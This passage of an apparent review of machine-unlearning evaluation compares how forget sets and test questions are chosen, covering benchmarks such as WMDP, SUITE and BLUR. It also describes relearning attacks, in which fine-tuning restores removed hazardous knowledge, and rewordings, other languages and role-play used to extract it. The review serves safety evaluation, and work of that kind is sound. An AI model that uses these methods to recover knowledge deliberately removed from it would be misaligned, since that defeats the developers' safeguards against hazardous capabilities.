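| Biology, NPO | 35.4 | 74.1 | 72.5 |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 55.5 | 73.6 | 73.3 |
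| Cybersecurity, NPO | 55.5 | 68.2 | 67.2 |

General knowledge was also about as good after unlearning from 5% of the full set as after unlearning from all of it. None of the three more elaborate ways of choosing the 5% was consistently better than choosing it at random.

The small sets need more passes. RMU normally makes one pass through the full forget set, but with a random 1% of it, RMU needed more than 70 passes to match that result. Seventy passes through 1% of the data involve about 70% as much training as one pass through all of it, so using the small set reduces the data needed much more than the training. The amount of training seems to matter more than the variety of the documents.

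Pal and colleagues attribute the effect to keywords. They had a language model pick out the words in each small set that were most relevant to the subject, then ran unlearning on those words alone. This produced most of the effect on the biology questions. The unlearned models also wrote gibberish when given a passage about bacteria to continue, whether the forget set was the full one, the 5% subset or the keywords. RMU had apparently trained the models to fail when the input contains the subject's vocabulary, and a random 5% of the documents contains enough of that vocabulary to produce the effect.

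The coherence of the forget sets plausibly explains these results. Pal and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from correlations among the documents and might shrink considerably if the documents were independent and identically distributed. Independence probably wouldn't be enough, though, because articles drawn independently from the virology literature would still share most of their vocabulary. Redundancy would disappear only if the items had little in common, as with the phone numbers of 600 strangers, where forgetting 30 numbers should not make a model forget the other 570. Pal and colleagues did not test such a set, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

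The WMDP test also makes a small set look sufficient, because its questions cover a subject rather than particular documents. MUSE is more demanding because it checks whether a model can continue the forget texts word for word. Small random sets reduced that ability too, even though a random 5% of a book shares almost no text with the other 95%, so the methods must have weakened the model's recall of similar text more generally.

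Other work gives mixed evidence on how much of a forget set is redundant. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) reports that hiding up to about 30% of each forget text leaves unlearning largely unaffected. But in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), where a language model wrote the forget sets, more varied sets were important for robust unlearning. In some of Pal and colleagues' tests, models that had unlearned from a small set also regained the removed knowledge faster, when later trained on unrelated data, than models that had unlearned from the full set.

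In *UPCORE*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) found that unlearning damages the rest of the model more when the forget set is more spread out in the model's internal representation, and that pruning the outliers reduced the damage. If this holds in general, removing a set of unrelated facts should do more damage than removing a coherent set of the same size.

### Random facts that share a text with retained ones

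A more direct reason why random facts can be harder to remove is that they may appear in the same training texts as facts the model should keep. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, used a dataset of 862 facts about 100 invented people, such as their parents, birthplaces and jobs. They trained models on short biographies that each combined several facts, then chose 100 facts at random to remove. If the facts are spread evenly, about two-thirds of the biographies contain at least one of these 100 facts, and almost all of those also contain facts to be kept.

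For comparison, the researchers used TOFU with its original split, in which the model must forget everything about 2 of the 200 authors, so no text mixes facts to remove with facts to keep. Unlearning was much harder when a text did mix them. The two datasets also differ in other ways, but Wu and colleagues tested this explanation directly and found that unlearning works better when each training text contains only facts to forget or only facts to keep. A random forget set is the stricter test in this case. It is also realistic, because someone may want only their address removed from a biography.

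Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, provide a mathematical account of this conflict. Let g_f and g_r be the gradients of the loss on the forget set and on the retain set, the directions in which a small change to the weights raises each loss fastest. Suppose that a developer makes one small change Δw of length at most R, and wants to raise the forget loss by at least Q. The best such change solves

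minimise g_r · Δw, subject to g_f · Δw ≥ Q and ‖Δw‖ ≤ R

The quantity being minimised is the approximate rise in the retain loss, or the damage done. For gradients of fixed length, the minimum damage never falls as the dot product κ = g_r · g_f increases. Some damage is unavoidable when

κ > ‖g_r‖ √(‖g_f‖² − Q²/R²)

Geometrically, this condition depends on the angle between the two gradients. The largest possible rise in the forget loss is R‖g_f‖. If the developer wants half of that rise, damage is unavoidable when the angle is less than 30 degrees, and if the developer wants 90% of it, the threshold is about 64 degrees. A fact that shares a paragraph with retained facts is likely to have a gradient close in direction to theirs, while a self-contained topic may not.

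The result covers only one small step, and the gradients change as unlearning proceeds. It also shows that the coherence of the forget set does not determine the damage. Removing a coherent topic can do little damage if its text is unlike everything else, and a lot if the retain set includes a closely related topic.

### Near-copies left in the retain set

In the extreme case, the retain set still contains paraphrases of the target. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used questions and answers about harmful acts, such as sabotaging a neighbour's car, as targets and wrote 50 paraphrases of each. They trained small language models on the targets and paraphrases, then applied eight unlearning methods to the targets alone.

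After unlearning, the models still gave answers close to the correct ones when asked the paraphrased questions. Under all but one of the methods, their answers overlapped with the correct ones more than before they had learned the material, though less than before unlearning. The remaining method damaged the model so much that it lost its basic ability to answer. Including paraphrases of the target in the training data also helped the models recall the target itself after unlearning.

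Choosing single records at random runs into this problem whenever a dataset contains near-copies. Choosing the whole group of near-copies avoids it. Repetition may even help in that case, since Wu and colleagues found that facts were easier to unlearn if the model had learned them from several paraphrases.

Xu and colleagues conclude that most methods fail to meet the original definition of unlearning, which requires removing all of a sample's influence. In their image experiments, the target was still recoverable from similar pictures even after retraining without it. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the aim is to delete one record or to remove the knowledge in it. Because of the cost, they did not retrain their language models, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining knowledge came from imperfect unlearning and how much from the paraphrases.

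### Entangled facts and the "Spotless Mind" study

So far, overlap with other knowledge has made a target harder to remove. But Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found that whether overlap makes removal harder or easier can depend on the method.

The study covers two domains, the Harry Potter books and the US senators of 2000–2010. Each domain has a graph connecting people, places, objects and events that appear together in the source text. The Harry Potter graph has 1,296 entities and 35,922 connections, and the senators' graph has 1,550 entities and 53,835 connections. For each domain, 300 prompts were written or collected. GPT-4 then rephrased each prompt as an emotional appeal, a logical argument and a request from an authority, which brought the total to 1,200 prompts per domain.

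Their main entanglement score measures how close the entities in a prompt are to the centre of the domain:

score = Σ (mentions of the entity in the prompt) × 0.85^(steps to the nearest central entity)

The central entities are the main characters in one domain and the most prominent senators in the other. A prompt that mentions Harry Potter and a character two steps from the nearest central character, once each, scores 1 + 0.85² ≈ 1.72. The score is a sum, so each additional name also raises it.

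The researchers applied two unlearning methods to four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. WHP, named after the earlier study *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains a model to continue prompts about the target with generic text. GA+KL directly raises the loss on the target and penalizes changes to the model's output on other text. Several language models, calibrated against human ratings, then judged whether each response was factual.

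Before unlearning, models recalled more for prompts with higher entanglement scores, with average correlations between score and recall of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning with WHP, the correlations were weaker, at 0.16 to 0.33. After GA+KL, they were negative in all eight combinations of domain and model, at −0.14 to −0.25, meaning that more entangled prompts were less likely to get a factual response.

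Shah and colleagues argue that WHP hides an answer but leaves its associations intact, so the model can still recover a well-connected fact through many of them. Their explanation for GA+KL is that entangled facts share parameters with many others in the forget set, so each step of gradient ascent on one of these facts also damages the others. This is plausible, but they did not look inside the models to check it. GA+KL also removed more knowledge than WHP in every case, so the reversal could result from stronger unlearning rather than a different kind of unlearning. Comparing the two methods at equal strength would help settle this. The negative correlations are also small, corresponding to between 2% and 6% of the variation in recall.

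To test for causation, the researchers rewrote 100 prompts with low scores and 100 with high scores in each domain. They raised scores by naming more entities and lowered them by removing names. The table shows the share of factual responses before and after rewriting.

| Change to the prompt | After WHP | After GA+KL |
|---|---|---|
| Names added, score raised | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| Names removed, score lowered | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

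All four changes go in the direction that the correlations predict, and Shah and colleagues call this their central evidence that the relationship is causal. But their examples suggest that the rewrites changed the question, although they say it stayed the same. One rewrite turned "Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends during the battle" into a sentence that names the spell, two friends, the place and the battle. A rewrite in the other direction turned a sentence naming four students and Voldemort into one about "several students" in "a hidden room". Rewrites like these change how much information a model receives and how many facts it could get right or wrong. The instructions to the judges, as printed in the paper, contain the response but not the prompt, so the judges could also count a response as factual when it doesn't supply the fact in question.

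Two other results fit poorly with the reversal. In their original wording, the high-scoring prompts had better recall after GA+KL than the low-scoring ones (0.37 against 0.13), although the negative correlation implies the opposite. Prompts phrased as requests from an authority had the highest average entanglement score of the four phrasings, yet after GA+KL they raised recall by 5 to 17 points over the original wording in every model and domain. The negative correlation holds among prompts with the same phrasing, but evidently not across phrasings.

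The correlational result is still consistent enough to undermine the rule that closely connected knowledge is always harder to remove. Within one coherent topic, one method may leave the central facts intact while another removes them most thoroughly. An evaluator who tests only central facts, or only obscure ones, could therefore rank the two methods incorrectly.

### From a request to a forget set

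Unlearning benchmarks come with a forget set, but a songwriter who wants a model to stop reproducing a song provides only its title and perhaps its lyrics. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) built the CleanSlate benchmark to test how well a developer can turn such a request into a usable forget set. It covers 50 books and 4,616 songs from the US Billboard charts.

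A song is a coherent target, but the text a model learns it from is widely scattered. The researchers found parts of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of one training corpus, including a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. Some of the text may be older than the song. About 20% of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd matched a corpus compiled before its release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

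Each experiment involved a request to suppress 50 works that the model could partly reproduce. The researchers gave the model 100 characters of a work and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 100 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.001. A successful method should make those 50 works unextractable without affecting other works.

The forget sets were built by keyword search, by exact-match search, and by directly using the passages later used to test the model. A real developer could not use the third method, but it removes the problem of finding the right text. The table gives the percentage reduction in extractable passages, averaged over three models, first for the works requested for removal and then for the other works.

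| Forget set | SimNPO | RMU | UNDIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 10.5 / 18.7 | 32.8 / 35.5 | 98.2 / 83.5 |
| Exact-match search | 7.9 / 20.6 | 34.8 / 44.3 | 84.5 / 79.0 |
| Test passages | 100 / 84.9 | 67.5 / 66.1 | 100 / 84.1 |

The same keyword-search forget sets led to almost no suppression with SimNPO and almost complete suppression with UNDIAL. SimNPO ranked last on both kinds of search result and tied for first on the test passages. A comparison of methods on one forget set may therefore be a poor guide to which method to use with a forget set from another source. The sets also differed in size, and larger ones led to more training, so their content may not explain the whole difference.

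No combination was selective. With SimNPO and the search results, other works lost more than the requested ones on average. Even with exactly the right passages, SimNPO and UNDIAL suppressed about 85% of the extractable passages from works that nobody had asked to remove. General abilities fell by an average of 5.1 points with SimNPO and hardly changed with UNDIAL.

Jha and colleagues suspect that recall of other works falls because songs and books share phrases and sources. Another possibility is that the models learned not to continue lyrics at all, since every forget example, like the test, consisted of 100 characters of text followed by the next 100. Consistent with this, with SimNPO and the test passages, accuracy on questions about the content of the works fell by only 6.5 points on average over six models, while verbatim recall of the other works fell by 86%. Each request drew its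 50 works from across the whole collection. Requests limited to a single artist or genre could help separate the explanations, because shared phrases should reduce recall most for similar works, whereas a general tendency not to continue lyrics should affect all songs about equally.

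## Language models: which questions are used to check that a topic is gone

After unlearning, a developer needs two sets of test questions, one about the removed topic and one about what the model should still know. Easy questions can hide two errors, which Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) call under-forgetting and over-forgetting in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. A model under-forgets if it fails on familiar wordings but still reveals the fact when the question is reworded. It over-forgets if it also loses related facts it should have kept.

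A random sample of general questions will usually miss over-forgetting, because few of them are close to the removed topic. Suppose a developer draws 100 questions at random from a pool of 10,000, ten of which are about the space shuttle. About nine times in ten, the sample will contain none of the shuttle questions, so a model that had forgotten everything about the shuttle would lose no marks.

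### The Challenger disaster in SUITE

Peleg and colleagues built SUITE, a collection of training and test questions, to measure both errors. Their main example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. They compiled 25 facts about the disaster with the help of language models and wrote three kinds of question about each:

- A direct question names the disaster and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart.
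- A reverse question supplies the fact and asks which shuttle it applies to.
- An indirect question leaves out the name. It might ask how far into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred, so the model first has to work out which disaster that was.

Each question has 15 rewordings. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of its test questions reveals it.

The retained questions fall into 16 tiers, ordered by closeness to the disaster. Tier 0 covers facts about the shuttle Challenger other than its loss, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers cover the shuttle Columbia, other accidents and other space missions. Further questions check the effect of superficial resemblance to the forget questions. Some copy the form of a forget question, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. Others reuse a word, such as "Challenger" in a question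 about the depth of the Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the Mariana Trench.

For comparison, the researchers made a cut-down version that follows the design of an older benchmark. It has only direct questions about the disaster, and its retained questions come from tiers 1 to 5 and are reworded from questions in the training data. The researchers applied six unlearning methods to a small Llama model using the cut-down data, then scored the resulting models on both the full and cut-down versions.

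The methods include GradDiff, NPO and RMU. Another, PDU, treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. JensUn trains the model to refuse instead of answering, and JensUn++ is the researchers' own improved version. The table gives percentages. Lower is better in the first two columns of numbers, and closer to the original model's figure is better in the other three.

| Method | Facts still known, older test | Facts still known, SUITE | Tiers 1–5, older test | Tiers 1–5, new questions | Tier 0 |
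|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 100 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 44 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 16 | 44.9 | 13.6 | 0 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 26.9 | 36.0 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 24.1 | 32.0 | 0 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 0 |
| PDU | 12 | 92 | 46.4 | 24.0 | 12 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 76.5 | 20.8 | 16 |

RMU looks nearly perfect on the older test, but SUITE shows that its model retained all 25 facts. Some increase is built into the scoring, because one revealing answer is enough to count a fact as retained, so extra questions can only raise the total. Reverse questions may also exaggerate the increase, and they account for most of it for PDU and NPO. A model that retains only the fact that Challenger broke apart can name the shuttle that did so after 73 seconds, even if it has lost the 73 seconds. But indirect questions don't have this weakness, and adding them to the direct ones was enough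 to raise RMU's figure from 4% to 80%.

The older test was just as misleading about retention. On tiers 1 to 5, the model unlearned with NPO scored almost three times as high as the original model because it had learned the answers to those questions during unlearning. On new questions from the same tiers, its score fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. No method kept the score on tier 0 above 16%, compared with 44% for the original model.

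RMU also seems to react to a word rather than to a topic. Peleg and colleagues gave the unlearned models ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", including one about the muscle car. The RMU model wrote gibberish for all ten. When the researchers put the word in lowercase, the model gave plausible, though often wrong, answers. This fits Pal and colleagues' finding that keywords account for most of what RMU learns from a forget set.

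The researchers then repeated the unlearning with SUITE's full training data. The share of facts the models still knew fell from 96% to 12% for NPO and from 92% to 36% for PDU, but stayed at 100% for RMU. They conclude that the choice of data matters at least as much as the choice of method. But the new data include reverse questions, so the models were trained on one of the question types used in the test. For NPO, the share fell from 92% to zero on reverse questions alone, but only from 28% to 12% on direct and indirect questions together.

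SUITE could have gaps, since its designers chose both the tiers and the kinds of question. In a later experiment, they made models forget four topics in turn, then tried questions in French and Spanish, role-playing and other ways of getting round a refusal. These raised the share of known facts by at most two percentage points, which is good evidence that the three basic kinds of question had already revealed most of what the models still knew.

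### A test set generated from the forget set

Writing SUITE took a good deal of manual checking. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, instead generate related test sentences automatically:

1. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set alone. If a sentence becomes more likely as a result, the model can learn something about it from the forget set.
2. They take a sentence that the original model has written as a continuation of forget-set text, and change its wording to move its internal representation away from the forget set. The model then rephrases the result, favouring words that the fine-tuned copy finds likely. They repeat this step several times.
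3. They keep the sentence if fine-tuning made it sufficiently more likely, if it is fluent, and if it is far enough from its 100 nearest neighbours in the forget set. The minimum distance is 1.5 times the average for the forget set's own sentences.

A hundred such sentences are enough for a test. The procedure never uses the unlearned model, so it doesn't search for that model's failures. But the researchers designed the distance rule to favour sentences on which they expect the usual measures to be unreliable.

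The experiments covered three language models, three forget sets and two unlearning methods, each scored with seven common measures of forgetting, for a total of 126 comparisons between a forget set and its related set. In 77 of them (61.1%), the two average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation. The related text looked less thoroughly forgotten in 68 of those 77 and more so in the other nine. The difference exceeded the threshold in 38 of 42 comparisons when the forget set was a fantasy novel, but in only 17 of 42 when it was a collection of toxic comments.

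The measures have no agreed pass mark, so the 61.1% can't be read as the share of models that would go from passing to failing. The figure also depends on the distance rule. When the researchers required no extra distance, the differences for their Llama model were generally below one standard deviation, and some were near zero. They also compared scores only after unlearning. Sentences written by a language model tend to be more predictable than a novelist's, so some of the difference may have existed before unlearning.

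Jia and colleagues also report a less convincing experiment with fan fiction. They trained a model on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, made it forget one of the novels, and checked the result with a membership inference score. Fan-fiction sentences that were far from the novel in the model's internal representation tended to score as "not unlearned". The researchers treat this as a fault in the measure, but they had trained the model on the fan fiction and had not made it unlearn those texts, so a measure designed to detect training data should still detect them.

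### Questions that join a forgotten and a retained fact

*Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested forgetting and retention with separate questions. A method can do well on such a test by distinguishing the two kinds of question. The researchers therefore put two TOFU questions into a single prompt, one about an author the method should have removed from the model and one about an author it should have kept.

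A model retrained without the first author invented an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. The unlearned models treated both questions alike. One, trained by preference optimisation to prefer refusals, refused both. Another used ECO, a method with a classifier that recognises questions about forgotten material, and answered both, revealing the fact it was supposed to hide. Both methods did well on the retained questions alone but much worse on the same questions in pairs. Gradient ascent started with a lower score, but pairing hardly changed it.

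Thaker and colleagues made an even smaller change to multiple-choice questions on general subjects. They replaced one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in WMDP's forget texts. The original model's accuracy generally rose a little with this change, but the accuracy of the model treated with RMU fell by about 28 points, almost to the level of guessing.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) turned both ideas into a benchmark called BLUR. It joins forget and retain questions from TOFU, WMDP, a Harry Potter test and RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people. Its retention score is the share of the original model's answer that reappears, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. The table shows the scores after gradient ascent.

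| Benchmark | Retained question alone | Joined to a forget question |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| RWKU | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| WMDP | 0.23 | 0.06 |

Scores fell similarly under the other unlearning methods, but it's hard to know how much of each fall comes from unlearning. Hu and colleagues always compare answers with the original model's answer to the retained question alone, and they give no score for the original model on joined questions. In one of their examples, the original model states Euler's theorem quite differently when a question about a virus comes first, so it would lose points too, even without unlearning.

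For multiple-choice questions, BLUR picks the inserted term at random from a list of keywords. Accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7% for RMU but changed by less than two points for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. RMU's drop of about 11 points is smaller than its 28-point drop with "SARS-CoV-2". The choice of word may well explain the difference, since a random keyword will often be one the model has learned to react to less strongly.

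### Clean attribution or realistic difficulty

Some researchers prefer the questions used for unlearning to be very different from those used for testing. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, studied how to remove findings that later research has overturned. They extracted claims from papers in computer science and medicine, and from papers that journals had since retracted. They wrote up to eight questions about each claim and divided them into two sets. If a method removes the claim itself, unlearning with one set should also lower the model's score on the other.

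Forgetting on the first set usually didn't carry over to the second. In one experiment on computer science claims, a model's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.2% on the first set but only from 89.2% to 88.2% on the second. There were exceptions, such as a Llama model that unlearned the retracted claims by a version of NPO. Its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 33.1% on the first set and from 76.2% to 12.8% on the second. Its score on a general-knowledge test also dropped by nearly 14 points, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been general damage.

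Paul and colleagues are demanding about wording, but they want the claims to be forgotten to be distant from the knowledge to be kept. For each paper with claims to forget, they found the retained question most similar to any of the paper's own questions. On a scale where 1 means that two questions' embeddings point in the same direction, these highest similarities averaged about 0.53, and none reached 0.8. They consider this a validation of the dataset because it means duplicated questions cannot explain the results.

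Clean attribution matters because, if a retained question depends on a forgotten fact, a wrong answer could indicate either damage to the model or successful forgetting, and the score does not distinguish them. Thaker and colleagues make the same point about RWKU, whose questions on "neighbouring" knowledge may overlap with what the model is supposed to forget.

The similarity check is less reassuring than it seems because it leaves out the retained paper that corresponds to each forget paper, where close overlap is most likely. The dataset also contains closer material, including background details from the same papers as the forgotten claims, and most methods that also trained on retained questions preserved these details well.

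The case for realistic difficulty is that users don't keep questions about forgotten and retained topics separate, and that a method may score well by exploiting obvious differences between the two sets. Thaker and colleagues give two examples. A filter that refused whenever a TOFU author's full name appeared in a question or answer scored at least 99.7% on every version of the test, although the model behind it had forgotten nothing. An early version of ECO's classifier could tell WMDP's forget questions from retained ones because the test software began many of the retained ones with an introductory phrase containing the word "college". Without that phrase, its accuracy was 37%, worse than guessing.

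A prompt can be difficult and still have a clear right answer. Joining two unrelated questions makes the prompt difficult, but the right response to each half remains clear, as the retrained model's answers show. SUITE goes further by using closely related facts, but its designers checked by hand which ones should stay. Using only facts far from the forgotten topic is an easy way to avoid ambiguity, but it leaves out the cases where over-forgetting is most likely.

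### Neighbouring concepts in image generators

If two concepts share much of their internal representation, it may be impossible to remove one without harming the other. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) examined this in text-to-image models in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*. For example, they tried to stop a model from drawing horses while keeping its ability to draw donkeys.

They measure overlap by κ, the fraction of the target's region in the model's activation space that other concepts also occupy. In practice, they estimate it as the share of activations from prompts about the target that lie close to an activation from a neighbouring concept. Dogs have an estimated κ of 0.89, horses 0.81 and castles 0.27. Under assumptions about how activations affect the resulting picture, the researchers prove that

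γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest chance, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. γ is how far the edit moves activations, on average, for prompts about other concepts, and L limits how fast the chance of drawing a concept can change as activations move. If ε is 0.05, the minimum γ is about 0.77/L for horses and 0.26/L for castles. The edit has to move activations throughout the target's region, so it also moves the shared part.

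None of the 13 methods tested combined strong removal with strong preservation of neighbours. After STEREO, one of the most thorough, the model almost never drew the target, even for indirect prompts such as a jockey at a racetrack. But STEREO's score for preserving neighbours averaged only 18.0 over five targets. SEOT, a gentler method, scored 85.1, but the model still drew the target for 24.5% of indirect prompts. Damage to neighbours also grew with overlap. STEREO's preservation score fell steadily from 31.96 for castles, which had the least overlap, to 1.81 for dogs, which had the most.

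The bound is a minimum and concerns activations rather than picture quality, so it doesn't show that all of this damage is unavoidable. STEREO's low score even for castles suggests that much of the harm comes from the method itself. Still, the pattern matches SUITE's, where tier 0 shows the largest losses even for the best method. An evaluator who drew neighbours at random from everything a model can depict would mostly pick distant ones and see little of this damage.

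### How much a deletion request covers

If the aim is only to delete a record, it would be unfair to fail an unlearning method because the model still does well on similar sentences. Jia and colleagues say their related test sets are unnecessary for exact deletions, such as removing personal information for privacy.

They reply that requests about copyright or safety usually have a broader purpose. A language model generalises from its training text, so removing particular sentences can leave behind the abilities it learned from them. For such requests, the forget set is only a sample of the knowledge to remove, so the test has to include material outside it.

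The reply is convincing for hazardous knowledge, but it doesn't settle where the related knowledge ends. Jia and colleagues count it as a failure if the model keeps its ability on related text, whereas Peleg and colleagues count it as a failure if the model loses that ability in tier 0. Both can be right, because the first group is looking for what a model can infer from the forget set and the second for separate facts about the same subject. Someone has to draw the line between the two before the test. For Steve Jobs's illness, another of SUITE's topics, the model should forget the medical details but still know about Jobs's career. The line is harder to draw in an example from Hu and colleagues, where a model that has unlearned bioweapons is asked whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is an ordinary medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is also a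 potential weapon, and they say it is unclear what a good unlearned model should answer.

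## Relearning tests, where a random split can be the stricter one

In the tests described so far, the evaluator questions the model as the unlearning method left it. These tests cannot show whether a missing fact is gone from the model's weights or is still there but harder to bring out. A *relearning test* is meant to distinguish these cases. The evaluator fine-tunes the unlearned model on some data, then checks whether other removed knowledge also comes back.

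The evaluator usually has to divide the removed material into a part for fine-tuning and a part for testing. A random division puts closely related items on both sides, as it did in the pool of twenty attack families. That overlap helped the detector under evaluation, but in a relearning test it helps the attacker, who is trying to undo the unlearning. Suppose 100 removed facts fall into ten groups of ten. An attacker who gets a random half of the facts has about five from every group, while an attacker who gets five whole groups has none from the other five. If fine-tuning on some facts helps at all to recover related ones, the random split is the harder test for the unlearning method.

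Related facts may revive knowledge that the model still holds, or they may let it work out the answer afresh. Only revived knowledge counts against the unlearning method.

### Facts that no one can guess from one another

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test in which the model should not be able to work out the answer afresh. They chose facts that are practically impossible to guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and proceeded in four steps:

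1. Divide the facts into two sets, T and V.
2. Apply an unlearning method to both.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Test it on V.

Since T contains no information about V, any rise in accuracy on V must come from information still in the weights. Training on T can recover that information because the unlearning method may have taught the model to get such questions wrong in general, which the new training reverses.

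The test is based on a strict standard, under which a method has removed an answer completely if and only if the unlearned weights contain no information about it. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) must be 0, where Y is the answer to a question, θ is the weights of the trained model and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the unlearned weights should differ only by the chance variation of training. Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V as a rough substitute for this mutual information.

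They built four datasets and split each into five equal parts, using four as T (628 questions) and one as V (157 questions).

| Dataset | Facts to remove | Division into T and V |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events of the 20th century | Random |
| MMLU | Answers to exam questions | By groups of whole subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | Hazardous knowledge, without near-duplicate questions | Random |
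| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | Random |

The main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three unlearning methods: GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers. The first three datasets contained facts the model had learned in its original training. On these datasets, after fine-tuning on T, the models unlearned with each method reached at least 88% of the accuracy on V that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

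The figure is a ratio of accuracies, not the share of lost facts that came back. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 53%, for example, the ratio would be 88%. But a model that guessed among four options would score 25%, which is 42% of the original's accuracy. Measured from the guessing level, the recovery would be 28 points out of 35, or 80%. Stronger unlearning did not help much. Even when Deeb and Roger ran RMU so hard that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, the model's knowledge of dates came back.

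For the birthdays, recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so little of the removed knowledge had come back. The researchers had to teach the model the birthdays just before removing them, and they suspect that such late learning is superficial and easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks of invented facts, such as TOFU, may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

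The researchers checked independence directly only on the birthdays dataset. They fine-tuned a model that had never seen any of the birthdays on T, and its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, not far above guessing. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and fine-tuning on T recovered the removed birthdays. After a reviewer prompted the researchers to replace the duplicates, the recovery after GradDiff and training on wrong answers mostly disappeared. The few accidental links that the duplicates created between facts had apparently been enough to reverse the conclusion.

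Low recovery does not prove that a method has removed anything, because the method might hide each fact by a separate mechanism, and training on T would then undo only the mechanisms for T. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case. They taught a model the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the information had to remain in the first. They also made the model keep other people's birthdays so that it could not hide all of them. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, but fine-tuning on T brought it back to 83%. The test therefore detected the hidden information, although a method designed to use several mechanisms might still defeat it.

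### Random and clustered groups in a toy model

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) developed such a method in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* and first tried it on a toy problem simple enough to draw.

A classifier has to distinguish points in small clumps on a square from background points spread evenly over it. The classifier adds up 144 overlapping bumps arranged in a grid, and training sets the height of each bump. The researchers assign five clumps at random to each of three groups: A and B, which the classifier should forget, and R, which it should keep. Forgetting a clump means labelling its points as background.

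Standard unlearning removes A and B together. Layered unlearning first removes A while training the classifier to keep B and R, then removes A and B together while keeping only R. The table shows accuracy, averaged over ten runs, on one forgotten group before and after the classifier relearns the other.

| Group relearned | Group tested | Standard unlearning | Layered unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
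| B | A | 0.02 → 0.93 | 0.01 → 0.30 |
| A | B | 0.01 → 0.93 | 0.01 → 0.96 |

The layered method protects A but not B. Qian and colleagues attribute this to *inhibitors*, changes to the model that suppress part of what it has learned. The first stage creates an inhibitor for A alone, and the second may create one shared by both groups. Relearning B removes only the shared inhibitor, so A stays suppressed. Relearning A removes both inhibitors, so B returns as well.

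The researchers then grouped neighbouring clumps into clusters and assigned whole clusters to A, B or R, instead of assigning individual clumps at random. Relearning one group restored much less of the other, with both standard and layered unlearning. Under random assignment, a clump in A often has a neighbour in B, and the same bumps cover both, so raising those bumps to relearn B also raises the classifier's output over A. Whole clusters overlap less, so relearning B has less effect on A. Using more clumps increases both the overlap and the recovery.

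This is the clearest case in which random choice is the stricter test. A developer who tested standard unlearning only on whole clusters would overestimate how robust it is when the attacker's data are mixed in among the rest.

But some of the return to 0.93 may not be recovery. The score for retained data also counts how often the classifier labels background points correctly. That score was 0.96 after standard unlearning, but relearning B lowered it to 0.80, below the original classifier's 0.88. Relearning B probably also made the classifier label some of the surrounding background as "clump". The same training might therefore lead a classifier that had never seen A to label part of A correctly. The published scores don't cover such a classifier, so random assignment may be stricter partly because it allows more fresh learning, which Deeb and Roger rule out by using independent facts.

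### Random folds in language models

Qian and colleagues then tested the layered method on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They divided the questions in WMDP, MMLU and Years uniformly at random into two to four parts, or *folds*. The table gives accuracy on WMDP with three folds, where guessing gives 25%. The layered method removed the folds in the order A, B, C. The attacker fine-tunes the model either on multiple-choice questions or on ordinary text about the same material.

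| Fold relearned | Fold tested | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, text | Layered RMU, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
| C | A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| C | B | 39 | 34 | 44 | 42 |
| A | C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |

The barrier again works in one direction, and it is weaker against an attacker who uses ordinary text. Layering also helped SimNPO, and the benefit was more even across the two directions. When the attacker relearned A from questions, accuracy on C was 41% with layered SimNPO and 50% with the standard version.

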